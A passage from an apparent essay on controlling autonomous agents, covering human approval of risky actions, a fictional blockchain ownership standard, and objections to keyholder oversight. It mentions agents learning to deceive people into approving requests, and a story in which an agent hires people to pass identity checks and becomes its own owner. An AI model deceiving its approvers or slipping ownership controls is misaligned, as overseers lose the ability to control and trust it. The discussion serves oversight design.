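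People can also approve individual actions. One interviewee suggested human "counselors" who could veto unusual or risky ones. In *TRUST* (2026), an agent needs approval from a decentralized auditing network before sensitive operations, such as payments and changes to files. Approval can prevent harm, but whoever approves an action needs to know something about it, so the agent gives up some privacy. Marino and Juels also warn that agents might learn to deceive people into approving their requests automatically.

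Hu and Fangting imagine how such arrangements develop over decades. In their fictional standard for 2035, every agent on a blockchain must have a human owner and an heir. Thieves respond by faking an owner's death, so the designers add several independent witnesses, a period for objections and a delay before any transfer. One character complains of "rebuilding, institution by institution" what the blockchain was meant to avoid. Eventually an agent hires people to pass identity checks and becomes its own owner on paper. The story is speculation, but a counterpart relying on five keyholders should still check whether they are five separate people.

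Someone who wants to keep the provider's safeguards could object that five keyholders can't see patterns across millions of accounts and may learn about a fraud only from its victims. The wrapper could send them reports, but that would reduce privacy further. Someone who wants no company to have a veto could object that three people can still silence a lawful but unpopular agent. That second risk may seem worse than a missed warning if the agent posts recipes, but if it can break into computers, even a day's delay could harm people who never agreed to the experiment.
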